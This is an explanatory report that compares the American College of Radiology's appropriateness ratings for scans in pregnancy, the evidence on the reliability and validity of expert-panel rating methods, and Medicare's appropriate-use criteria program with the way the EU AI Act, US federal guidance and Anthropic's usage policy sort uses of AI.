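The American College of Radiology's *Acute Pelvic Pain in the Reproductive Age Group* sorts patients by whether a pregnancy test is positive and whether doctors suspect a gynaecological cause. RadiologyInfo's patient summary of the same title lists gynaecological causes such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, a twisted ovary and an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb. It also lists other causes, such as appendicitis and diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall.

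A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis with contrast appears in all three categories across the four scenarios:

| Suspected cause | Pregnancy test | CT with contrast | MRI of abdomen and pelvis without contrast | Transvaginal ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gynaecological | Positive | Usually not appropriate | Usually not appropriate | Usually appropriate |
| Gynaecological | Negative | May be appropriate | Usually not appropriate | Usually appropriate |
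| Not gynaecological | Positive | May be appropriate | May be appropriate (disagreement) | Usually appropriate |
| Not gynaecological | Negative | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate | Usually appropriate |

Pregnancy lowers the CT scan's rating by one category, and so does a suspected gynaecological cause. The suspected cause therefore matters as much as the need to protect a fetus. It probably lowers the rating because ultrasound shows the womb and ovaries well, so CT adds less when the problem is likely to be there.

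The two "may be appropriate" ratings for CT probably have different explanations. For a pregnant patient who might have appendicitis, CT could find the problem but would expose the fetus to radiation. For a patient who is not pregnant and might have an ovarian cyst, that risk is absent, but ultrasound will probably be enough to make the diagnosis.

MRI without contrast uses no radiation or gadolinium, but it is rated "usually not appropriate" for a pregnant patient with a suspected gynaecological cause. A scan with little known risk can still get a low rating if it is unlikely to help.

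Doctors can use the table only if they know whether the patient is pregnant, and she may not know herself. The American College of Radiology cites a study in which 1% of patients of childbearing potential who had abdominal imaging were in the first trimester without knowing it. A hospital can reduce the number of missed pregnancies with a cheap test. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would usually find it much harder to learn which scenario applies to a user.

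### Suspected appendicitis

For appendicitis, the ACR rates the same scans for adults in general and for pregnant women. In both scenarios the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen, a fever and a high white blood cell count.

| Scan | Not pregnant | Pregnant |
|---|---|---|
| CT with contrast | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate |
| CT without contrast | May be appropriate | May be appropriate |
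| Abdominal ultrasound | May be appropriate | Usually appropriate |
| MRI without contrast | May be appropriate | Usually appropriate |
| MRI without and with contrast | May be appropriate | Usually not appropriate |

In pregnancy, MRI without gadolinium contrast rises to the top category, alongside ultrasound, while MRI with gadolinium falls to the bottom one. Omitting the contrast loses little, since a review of 30 studies found no significant difference in accuracy between MRI with and without it.

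The evidence for using MRI to diagnose appendicitis in pregnancy is good. Among 709 pregnant women at several institutions, MRI detected 96.8% of cases and correctly ruled out appendicitis in 99.2% of the women without it. The evidence for ultrasound is much weaker. In a study of 140 pregnant patients, radiologists could see the appendix in 8 of 117 ultrasound examinations, compared with 91 of 114 MRI scans. Ultrasound detected 18% of the appendicitis cases and MRI detected all of them. In another study, ultrasound detected 12.5% of cases and MRI again detected all of them.

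The American College of Radiology nonetheless calls ultrasound and MRI "equivalent alternatives" for these patients, meaning that a doctor would order only one of them. That is hard to reconcile with the studies it cites. Two other studies found that ultrasound worked about as well in pregnant women as in others, but that doesn't make it a good test if it often fails to show the appendix in either group. In practice, doctors often use both tests. In a multicentre study of appendicitis, 41% of the pregnant women had ultrasound and MRI, 29% had MRI alone, 22% had ultrasound alone and 5% had CT.

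CT stays in the middle category for pregnant patients, so hospitals that cannot offer MRI immediately can still consider it. One team tried low-dose CT on pregnant women when MRI was not immediately available, mostly after a negative or unclear ultrasound. The scan was conclusive for 24 of 29 women.

The panel also assumed that an expert would perform and read the scan. In a study of adults with suspected appendicitis, radiologists who specialised in MRI detected 97% of cases and cleared 93% of the patients who did not have it. Radiologists without that expertise detected 89% and cleared 83%. A small hospital may not have an expert available at night, so its choice may differ from the one the panel rated. Ratings of AI uses would depend on a similar assumption about the skill of whoever checks the output.

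### Suspected pulmonary embolism

For pulmonary embolism, the table compares pregnant patients with two groups of non-pregnant patients whom doctors would also want to scan: those with a positive D-dimer and those with a high probability of a clot.

| Scan | Positive D-dimer | High probability | Pregnant | Radiation level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT angiography | 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 to 10 mSv |
| Ventilation-perfusion scan | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 to 10 mSv |
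| MR angiography with contrast | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 mSv |
| MR angiography without contrast | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 mSv |
| Leg ultrasound | 3 | 5 (disagreement) | 8 | 0 mSv |

A ventilation-perfusion scan uses radioactive tracers to compare where air and blood flow in the lungs. A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how sensitive different organs are.

The median rating for CT angiography is only one point lower for the pregnant patient than for the others, but far fewer panellists gave it the top rating of 9. Four did so for the pregnant patient, compared with 14 for patients with a positive D-dimer and 16 for those with a high probability of a clot.

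The fetus lies outside the beam in CT angiography of the lungs, so part of the concern may be for the mother. Clark and colleagues report that breast tissue becomes more sensitive to radiation in pregnancy. They cite an estimate that the scan gives the breast of an average-sized patient at least 20 mGy, compared with the 3 mGy that the ACR recommends for a standard mammogram.

MR angiography with contrast uses no ionising radiation, but its rating falls from 5 to 1 when the patient is pregnant. Ten of the 18 panellists gave it a 1, two a 2, four a 3, one a 6 and one a 7. The American College of Radiology does not list the panellists' reasons, but the gadolinium in the contrast agent is the obvious explanation, because the rating for MR angiography without contrast barely changes.

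The panel had little research to support such a large drop. The ACR cites 12 references on contrast MR angiography for non-pregnant patients and calls that evidence "strong", but for the pregnant patient it cites only one, with the lowest quality grade, and calls the evidence "limited". A low rating still makes sense because CT and ventilation-perfusion scans are good alternatives, so there is little reason to accept an unknown risk to the fetus. Without those alternatives, the same uncertainty about gadolinium might justify a higher rating.

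The rating for leg ultrasound rises instead, from 3 for patients with a positive D-dimer to 8 for pregnant patients. Doctors treat a clot in the leg with the same blood-thinning drugs as a clot in the lung, so finding a leg clot can spare a pregnant patient the chest scan.

### What the radiation level leaves out

The ACR prints a relative radiation level beside each rating, using a row of symbols to show a range of doses. Three symbols, for example, mean 1 to 10 mSv for an adult. Johnson and colleagues explain that the ranges describe effective dose, which combines the doses to all the organs according to their sensitivity. The ranges are useful for comparing scans but not for estimating a particular patient's risk. A 40-year-old is three to four times more likely than an 80-year-old to develop cancer from the same exposure, but the symbols beside the scan are the same for both.

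There is a separate set of dose ranges for children but none for fetuses. CT angiography of the lungs and contrast CT of the abdomen and pelvis both carry three symbols, but the lung scan exposes the fetus only to scattered radiation, while the abdominal scan typically gives it 10 to 25 mGy. For X-rays, a dose of 1 mGy to the whole fetus counts as 1 mSv, so the fetal dose from the abdominal scan can exceed the top of the range printed for three symbols. The mother's effective dose is lower because it averages in organs outside the beam.

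The symbols also leave out hazards other than radiation. The panel gave contrast MR angiography the lowest possible rating in pregnancy, but it has the same zero-radiation symbol as ultrasound. Similarly, an AI label that described the risk to a typical user would leave out other people the system affects, such as a patient whose doctor relies on its advice.

Sorting scans by fetal dose would fix only part of this. The American College of Radiology offers hospitals a sample policy that does so, with three classes:

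- Negligible risk: scans that do not directly expose the pelvis. Staff need not ask about pregnancy.
- Low risk: scans that should give the fetus less than 50 mGy, including a single-pass CT of the abdomen and pelvis. Staff ask whether the patient could be pregnant.
- Substantial risk: scans that may exceed 50 mGy, and procedures that need fluoroscopy for an unpredictable time. Staff obtain a pregnancy test.

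These classes help a hospital decide how carefully to check for pregnancy. They cannot replace the ratings, because they don't account for benefit. CT of the abdomen and pelvis with contrast is "low risk" for both groups of pregnant patients with pelvic pain, but the panel rates it "usually not appropriate" for one group and "may be appropriate" for the other.

### Advice, not prohibition

None of these ratings is an absolute ban on a scan, as the word "usually" in the category names implies. Even the ACR's strong advice against gadolinium allows exceptions. Clark and colleagues give the example of a pregnant woman with cancer whose doctors need a contrast MRI to plan her treatment.

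The practice parameter is similarly flexible. Its preamble describes such documents as "not inflexible rules or requirements of practice" and leaves the final judgement to the doctor, who may depart from them because of the patient's condition, limited resources or newer knowledge. A doctor who departs substantially may want to record why. If a scan is critically urgent, staff should go ahead without finding out whether the patient is pregnant, and record that they did so.

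The American College of Radiology (ACR) also considers a woman's consent essential before any scan that uses radiation on her abdomen or pelvis if she is known to be pregnant. Hospitals may give her a detailed list of risks with numbers or a general description. The ACR's sample form is general. It states that the risk is very small and that her child's chances of a healthy life are nearly the same as any other child's in similar circumstances.

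Advice of this kind can still matter in court. The ACR states that its practice parameters do not set a legal standard of care, and in 2013 the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat one of the ACR's technical standards as a national rule on who may perform fluoroscopy. But in a 2003 Arizona case, a judge wrote in a concurring opinion that published guidelines from medical societies are useful in determining what care a doctor owes. A doctor is free to order a scan that the ACR lists as "usually not appropriate", but may later have to explain the decision in court.

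## How reliable are panel ratings, and do they change practice?

A hospital that relies on a rating needs to know whether another panel would have given the same one and whether patients do better when doctors follow it. Researchers have tested both, though mostly for operations rather than scans.

### Would another panel agree?

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, ran the RAND/UCLA method three times in parallel for both coronary revascularisation (restoring blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by widening a blocked artery with a balloon) and hysterectomy (removal of the womb). Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers used stratified random sampling to draw six panels of nine, each with a mix of specialties. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

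| Question | Agreement among the three panels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is coronary revascularisation inappropriate? | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
| Is coronary revascularisation necessary? | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The percentages are flattering, because two panels will agree on some scenarios by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

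A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two panels each reject 5% of scenarios as inappropriate, picking them at random. They will agree on 90.5% of scenarios, with both rejecting 0.25% and both accepting 90.25%. If real panels with the same rejection rate agree on 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. If each panel rejected half the scenarios, chance agreement would be only 50%, and 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

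Fitch and colleagues describe the coronary panels' reliability as good for appropriateness and excellent for necessity, but the hysterectomy panels' as "less than adequate". The percentages support this, with the coronary panels disagreeing about roughly one scenario in 20 and the hysterectomy panels about nearly one in four. But the kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical, probably because the coronary panels rejected very few scenarios. If the panels for each procedure had similar rejection rates, the published figures imply that the coronary panels rejected about 5 or 6% of scenarios and the hysterectomy panels more than a third.

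The coronary panels therefore agreed mostly about what to accept. After adjusting for chance, they agreed no better than the hysterectomy panels on what to reject. Ratings of AI uses could also look reliable mainly because panels agree on what to accept. If two panels each reject 5% of uses and agree on 95% overall, only half of the uses one panel rejects are also rejected by the other.

The researchers also applied each panel's criteria to patients who had actually had the procedures. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, so one panel could find twice as much overuse as another. The proportion classified as necessary varied by only 20%. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the method is "far from perfect", and that its criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.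 This makes sense because a panel's strictness affects the results for both hospitals in a comparison, so much of it cancels out, but a decision about a single patient involves no such comparison.

Random selection is a strength of this study, but the panels rated the same list of scenarios and had a similar mix of specialties, which affects ratings. Panels that differed in these ways would probably agree less. Agreement among the three panels also doesn't prove that their ratings are correct.

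Individual doctors vary more than panels do. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* compared physicians' ratings of 68 scenarios with an official panel's. As a group, the physicians matched the panel on 84% of scenarios, including 34 of the 36 it considered appropriate and seven of the ten it considered inappropriate. But individual physicians' agreement with the panel, measured by a weighted kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, ranged from 0.05, barely better than chance, to 0.76. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) likewise found that practising physicians generally agreed with experts about when to examine the coronary arteries after a heart attack, although doctors in New York and those employed by health maintenance organisations gave lower ratings.

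*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012) is a more recent review of 37 studies. When researchers repeated ratings for joint replacement, bypass surgery and an operation on the neck arteries, kappas ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. Between panels, they ranged from 0.52 to 0.83. These last two figures match the coronary kappas from 1998, and Shekelle is a co-author of the review, so it may add little independent evidence on agreement between panels. The review also covers only surgical procedures. The ACR's panels rate scans and use a shorter process, so their reliability could be quite different.

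### When a panel contradicts itself

Moderators look for ratings that make little clinical sense, but they miss some. For example, a panel might rate revascularisation as appropriate for a patient with a negative stress test but inappropriate for an otherwise identical patient with a positive one, even though a positive test suggests that the heart isn't getting enough blood.

Fitch and colleagues report 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 scenarios rated by the Spanish heart panel, and about 20 among 600 rated by the European endoscopy panel. Finding them takes clinical knowledge as well as logic, because some apparent contradictions have a good medical explanation. Most of the Spanish panel's inconsistencies were borderline cases, where a small change in one or two panellists' ratings would have changed the category.

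The Spanish team reconvened its panel, which unanimously changed some classifications, nearly always to more favourable ones. A panel can usually remove a contradiction by either raising one rating or lowering the other, so this step, like the rounding of tied medians, settled doubtful cases in favour of the procedure.

Researchers in Rotterdam fitted a regression model to all of a panel's ratings of treatments for an enlarged prostate, to separate the general pattern from random noise. Their software shows a doctor the panel's actual rating beside the model's estimate of the probability that a repeat of the process would find the treatment appropriate. For one type of patient, the estimates were 96% for surgery and 98% for an alpha-blocker drug. These numbers probably overstate the certainty, because the model was fitted to one panel's ratings and can't predict how a stricter panel would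 vote.

A similar check would be easy to run on ratings of AI uses. If a panel accepts a chatbot that answers patients without supervision, it should not reject the same chatbot when a nurse checks every answer, unless it can explain why.

### Do high ratings go to care that helps?

The best test of a rating is a trial whose results the panel could not have known. Such trials exist for carotid endarterectomy, in which a surgeon clears fatty deposits from an artery in the neck to prevent a stroke. Only one randomised trial of the operation existed when RAND's panel rated it in 1984, and six more followed over the next 14 years.

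Shekelle, Chassin and Park (1998), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria*, compared the old ratings with the new trial results. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none. This is impressive, though Chassin and Park had helped to develop the method they were testing. The 44 scenarios also accounted for only about 30% of operations in 1981. The trials did not test the ratings for the other 70%, which may include the harder cases, where doctors most need a panel.

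Other studies have compared patients who received a recommended procedure with patients who did not. *Validity of Criteria Used for Detecting Underuse of Coronary Revascularization* (Kravitz, 1995) studied 671 patients at six hospitals in Los Angeles County, all of whom met a panel's criteria for necessary revascularisation. Of those who had the procedure within a year, 8.7% died during follow-up, compared with 15.8% of the others. After adjustment for the extent of disease, symptoms, heart function and surgical risk, the odds of death were about half as high for patients who had the procedure (odds ratio 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.86). A study in northern Italy, *The consequences of under-use of coronary revascularization*, found an almost identical adjusted odds ratio of 0.48.

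Doctors did not assign these patients to treatment at random, so they may have operated on those who were healthier in ways the records did not capture. Timing could also distort the comparison, because a patient who dies in the first month cannot have surgery in the sixth. Kravitz got similar results when counting only procedures within 30 days, which makes the timing problem less worrying. The results suggest that the procedure helped these patients, but everyone in the Los Angeles study had met the criteria for necessity, so the results cannot show that patients with low ratings would have benefited less.

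In *Underuse of coronary revascularization procedures in patients considered appropriate candidates for revascularization* (Hemingway, 2001), a panel rated the scenarios before the study began, and doctors at three London hospitals then treated 2,552 patients without regard to the ratings. Among 1,353 patients for whom bypass surgery was appropriate, 26% received only medical treatment. They died or had a non-fatal heart attack at about four times the rate of those who had surgery. The link between rating and outcome was graded across the entire scale, which is better evidence that the ratings are meaningful than a comparison within the top band alone. But treatment was still not randomly assigned, and a fourfold difference is large enough to suggest that some patients who did not have surgery were sicker to begin with.

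Results from Ontario, reported in Cardiovascular Business, strengthen that suspicion. Among patients the criteria rated as uncertain candidates for revascularisation, 2.3% of those who had the procedure died, compared with 12.7% of those who did not. Among patients rated inappropriate, those who had it were more likely to have another episode of acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina (12% against 5.3%), but less likely to die (2.8% against 5.3%). Either the panel was too pessimistic about some of these patients or surgeons were choosing the ones most likely to survive, and only a randomised trial could show which.

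Scans and AI advice would be harder to test this way, since they help a patient only if they change what someone does.

### How quickly ratings go out of date

Panellists judge by the evidence available when they vote. New evidence can overturn a rating, and a new technique can make a procedure safe enough for patients who were previously poor candidates.

The ACR's ratings for acute pelvic pain show how long publication can take. *ACR Appropriateness Criteria® Acute Pelvic Pain in the Reproductive Age Group* (Olga Brook, Dadour and colleagues, 2024) came out in June 2024, labelled "2023 Update". The latest literature search the ACR lists for the topic ended more than two years earlier, in April 2022.

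The real gap may be longer, because the second of the two searches in the ACR's record seems to have been on the wrong topic. The search that ended in April 2021 used terms such as ectopic pregnancy, ovarian torsion and appendicitis, but the one that ended in April 2022 used terms for complications of kidney transplants. The pelvic search returned 572 articles and the kidney search 632, which add up to 1,204, and the ACR's summary counts 1,201 unique references from its searches. These totals suggest that staff ran the kidney search and counted its results, though somebody may only have pasted the wrong terms into the document. If staff did run the wrong search, the last systematic search for evidence on pelvic pain ended more than three years before publication. The panel's authors also suggested 15 articles themselves, and some of these may have been newer.

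A new edition can also rely mostly on old research. For the 2022 ratings on pain in the lower right abdomen, the ACR searched the literature up to October 2020, kept eight of the 73 articles it found, and carried over 71 of the 75 references from the previous edition. That may only mean that little had changed, but a reader who sees a recent date could easily assume that the evidence is recent too.

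According to Coulter and colleagues, the US National Institutes of Health treated its consensus statements as historical documents after five years and advised against basing decisions on them. Ratings of AI uses would need to expire much sooner, since AI systems change faster than medical scanners do.

### Getting ratings to the doctor in time

A rating can't affect a decision if the doctor never sees it. Fitch and colleagues acknowledge that RAND-style ratings are hard to use because of the same detail that attracts doctors to them. A doctor with a patient waiting will not search hundreds of tables for the matching scenario.

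RAND researchers condensed 2,332 hysterectomy scenarios into 102 and presented them as flow charts. The charts also show why some ratings are low. A hysterectomy may be inappropriate for a woman with abnormal bleeding only because nobody has yet taken a tissue sample or tried hormone treatment. Here "inappropriate" means "not yet", and a number alone would not tell the doctor what to do next. In Lausanne, researchers built a website that asked six questions about a patient with sciatica and returned the panel's votes on back surgery.

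Fitch and colleagues also proposed a way to encourage doctors to follow the ratings without forcing them. Doctors who departed from a recommendation would have to type a short reason, such as their hospital's lack of experience with the procedure. The reasons would go to a central website, where common ones could become new options in the criteria and mistaken ones could get a reply. In an AI scheme, the same arrangement could reveal which scenarios the panel had described badly.

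Publishing expert advice does not seem to be enough to change practice. Coulter and colleagues cite RAND research that found the National Institutes of Health's consensus panels had little effect on what physicians did. Decision-support software is meant to do better by showing doctors the criteria as they order a scan. In *Cosponsor the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act*, a handout for members of Congress, the ACR states that the software has led to more accurate ordering, fewer unnecessary scans and savings at institutions that use it.

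This is weak evidence, because the ACR was lobbying for a law that would promote such software, and hospitals that adopt it voluntarily may already be more careful about imaging than others. A convincing study would compare similar hospitals with and without the software, and check whether patients' diagnoses improved or doctors merely learned to enter the reasons that get a good rating.

### Medicare's attempt to make doctors consult the criteria

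In 2014, the US Congress tried to make consulting appropriateness criteria compulsory in Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the rule. Anyone ordering a CT, MRI, PET or other nuclear medicine scan for a Medicare outpatient would have to consult approved software, which would report whether any criteria applied and, if so, whether the order followed them. Doctors could still order a scan against the advice, but those whose ordering differed greatly from others' would eventually need prior approval.

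The requirement never took full effect:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2018 | Voluntary reporting began |
| January 2020 | A testing period began, in which Medicare did not refuse claims that lacked the information |
| July 2020 | CMS extended the testing period because of COVID-19 |
| November 2021 | CMS postponed full implementation until at least January 2023 |
| 2023 | CMS announced that testing would continue until further notice |
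| January 2024 | CMS paused the programme and rescinded its regulations |

Enforcement was a large part of the problem. The doctor ordering the scan had to consult the software, but the provider performing it had to report the consultation on its own Medicare claim. Reed Smith's *It has been a long road toward finding the right diagnostic scan* (2025), a law firm's account, explains that the penalties would have fallen mainly on imaging centres. A centre could lose payment because the ordering doctor had not consulted the software. Doctors also disliked the programme. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Sunsets Beleaguered Appropriate Use Criteria Program* calls its requirements burdensome, costly and duplicative. According to HHS, its parent department, CMS concluded that it had "exhausted all reasonable options" for making the programme work as the law required.

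Because Medicare never imposed the penalties, we cannot tell from its experience whether compulsory consultation improves care. A rule like this can fail over paperwork before anyone learns whether the ratings behind it are any good. A law that required people to consult ratings of AI uses would have to decide early whether to penalise the person who chooses the use or the company that supplies the system.

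The programme remains paused with no restart date, and CMS no longer approves software for it. The 2014 law still stands, however, and a bill to revise the requirement, the *Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission Act* (ROOT Act), reached the U.S. House of Representatives in October 2025. The ordering doctor would attest to having consulted the criteria, and Medicare would audit afterwards instead of checking each claim. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Applauds ROOT Act Inclusion in House Medicare Reform Bill* (2026) reports a projection that the change would save Medicare about $2 billion over ten years and patients another $1.5 billion. Doctors would need to document only that they had consulted the criteria, so those savings depend on whether doing so changes their minds.

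In July 2026, members of the House included the ROOT Act in a broader bill on Medicare payments, the Patients First Act. PCC (2026), a primary-care group that supports the broader bill, submitted a statement for a House health subcommittee's September hearing on it. In *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year?*, AHRA, an association of imaging managers, wrote that the ROOT Act was unlikely to pass before the November elections but might advance before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

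## How do laws and company policies now sort uses of AI?

A doctor can order a scan that the ACR rates poorly. Most AI rules allow less discretion, because lawmakers, government agencies and AI companies have sorted uses into categories and attached duties or bans to them. The European Union's AI Act, US guidance for federal agencies and Anthropic's usage policy each do this differently.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

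The AI Act became law in August 2024. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the Act's four categories of AI use: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans uses in the first category. It allows high-risk uses that meet requirements including risk management, data quality and technical documentation. For uses in the transparency category, companies must tell people certain things, such as that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act imposes few requirements on other uses.

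An AI system that finds tumours on scans could be high-risk and still well worth using, so "high risk" is not equivalent to a low ACR rating. The category works more like the ACR's sample policy on pregnancy, in which a scan's risk class determines how carefully staff check whether the patient is pregnant.

The bans are in Article 5, whose wording Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces. In outline, they cover:

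- manipulating people, or exploiting their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people's social behaviour and then treating them badly for unrelated reasons or out of proportion
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
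- inferring sensitive traits, such as religion or sexual orientation, from biometric data
- identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Few of these laws and policies ban a technology everywhere. Most restrict a technique only for certain purposes or in certain settings, so changing the technique, purpose or setting can make the use allowed.

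Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added the ban on sexual images in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it took effect on 2 December 2026. A company that supplies a system breaks the rule if it designed the system to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without much technical work and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A person or organisation that uses the system breaks the rule only by using it to make such images. The ban could therefore apply to one image generator but not to another with the same abilities and better filters.

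### High-risk uses and the exemption

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies when the system is a product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product, as with medical devices. The second applies when the system's use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes.

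The 2026 amendments narrowed the product route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Legislators made the change because companies could not tell from the old definition whether it applied to them.

Classification under Annex III depends on the supplier's intended purpose for the system. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier cannot use a disclaimer to avoid the high-risk category if people are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose. A system with several purposes needs a separate assessment for each. This is close to rating individual uses of AI, although the Act does not require a judgment of whether a use is worthwhile.

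A system on the Annex III list can still escape the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting job applications into a standard format.
2. It improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a report.
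3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment. It might flag a teacher whose marks have become unusually harsh.
4. It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a case file.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk category, so software that ranks job applicants by personal characteristics is high-risk even if a manager makes the final choice.

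The supplier decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the written assessment. The 2026 amendments kept the registration but shortened the form. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidelines require a narrow reading of the exemption because it departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. Even so, a supplier has an interest in concluding that its product is exempt, just as scanner manufacturers would if the ACR let them decide which scans its panel needed to consider.

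### How the lists change

Only new legislation can change the bans. The Commission can itself change the list of uses in Annex III, but Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, or six if either extends the period.

To add a use, the Commission must find that it belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as uses already on the list. *Article 7*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives eleven criteria for judging the risk. They include how widely people will use the system, how much harm it has already caused, whether a person can override it, whether those affected can opt out, and whether the damage can be undone. The tenth criterion is how large and how likely the system's benefits are.

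The Commission decides whether to add a use to the list by comparing its risk with that of the uses already there. For example, it considered AI cameras that detect traffic offences and left them off. Traffic offences are usually administrative matters with milder consequences than crimes, so it judged the cameras less risky than the police uses already listed. This method keeps the list consistent, but it also makes the original choices the standard for later ones, so if legislators set the threshold too high or too low in 2024, later decisions will repeat the mistake.

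The Commission must review both lists every year. For the first review, published in May 2026, it consulted national governments, collected 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and looked at 3,791 incidents in a database run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), which consists mostly of incidents covered by the media. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or were already covered by other EU law. The Commission examined about 30% in more detail, and roughly two thirds of those might have involved practices that were already banned or should be.

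Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission described a "significant number" of the others as content with the bans. Unlike an ACR panel, which does not treat a missing vote as approval, the Commission counted people who had skipped the question as content.

The review found one clear gap, sexual deepfakes, which Parliament and the Council closed seven weeks later. That is quick for legislation, but they were already negotiating the bill they used. The review drew on incidents up to May 2025 and consultations that ended in July 2025, so even an annual review of AI can rest on information that is a year old when it appears.

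### When the rules apply

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First set of bans | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. The European Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance, publishing its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) only in May.

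Systems already on sale when the requirements begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling copies of it for years without meeting them. Many companies may lose the exemption sooner because they tend to change their AI products often, but the rule gives them a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

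### US guidance on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies may use AI. It does not cover private companies' uses. It created a single category, "high-impact AI", to replace the Biden administration's separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety.

Under the federal guidance, AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or other significant effect, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Such decisions include those about civil rights, privacy, housing, credit, employment, and health and safety (ML Strategies, 2025). Ordinary commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, do not count as AI systems.

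Whether a use counts as high-impact depends heavily on how "principal" is interpreted. If an official reads an AI summary along with the rest of a benefits application and then decides, the use is probably not high-impact. If the AI recommends a refusal and the official nearly always agrees, it probably is high-impact, although written descriptions of the two arrangements could be identical. The EU exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision raises the same difficulty.

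For each high-impact use, the National Law Review reports that an agency must:

- test the system before deployment for both risks and benefits
- assess its purpose, expected benefit, performance and effects, before deployment and throughout its use
- train staff and make sure that people can intervene
- offer a remedy or an appeal to those affected
- pause or stop the use if it does not meet these requirements

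Agencies had a year to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They can waive the requirements, but they must report the waivers to OMB and publish them with a justification. If the justifications are specific, they could show where a rule fits real cases badly, like the typed reasons that Fitch and colleagues proposed for doctors.

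### Anthropic's usage policy

AI developers also restrict some uses that the law allows. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who uses its Claude models, including businesses that build products on them. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

The policy prohibits all users from using Claude to develop weapons, break into computer systems, spread disinformation, generate sexually explicit content, or track people without their consent, among other things. Some of these prohibitions are stricter than EU law. For example, the AI Act treats many police uses as high-risk and allows them with safeguards, whereas Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, prosecute or release.

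A second list covers eleven areas in which Anthropic allows AI use only on certain conditions, including medical and legal advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. In these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change an AI recommendation must review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The person affected must be told that AI was involved. Separate conditions apply to machines that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the machine at any time, and limits such as those on speed or dose must not depend on the model's output.

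Under the policy, explaining how a treatment works does not require review, but interpreting a particular patient's symptoms to recommend a treatment does. A company whose chatbot tells people at home whether their chest pain can wait would therefore need a qualified person to check each answer before users see it.

The outcome of a decision can also matter. Where the law permits, an insurer may use Claude to pay a claim without human review, but not to refuse one or pay only part of it, seemingly because a mistaken payment costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal could leave a patient untreated. An ACR panel could not make this distinction, because a scan's result is unknown when the doctor orders it.

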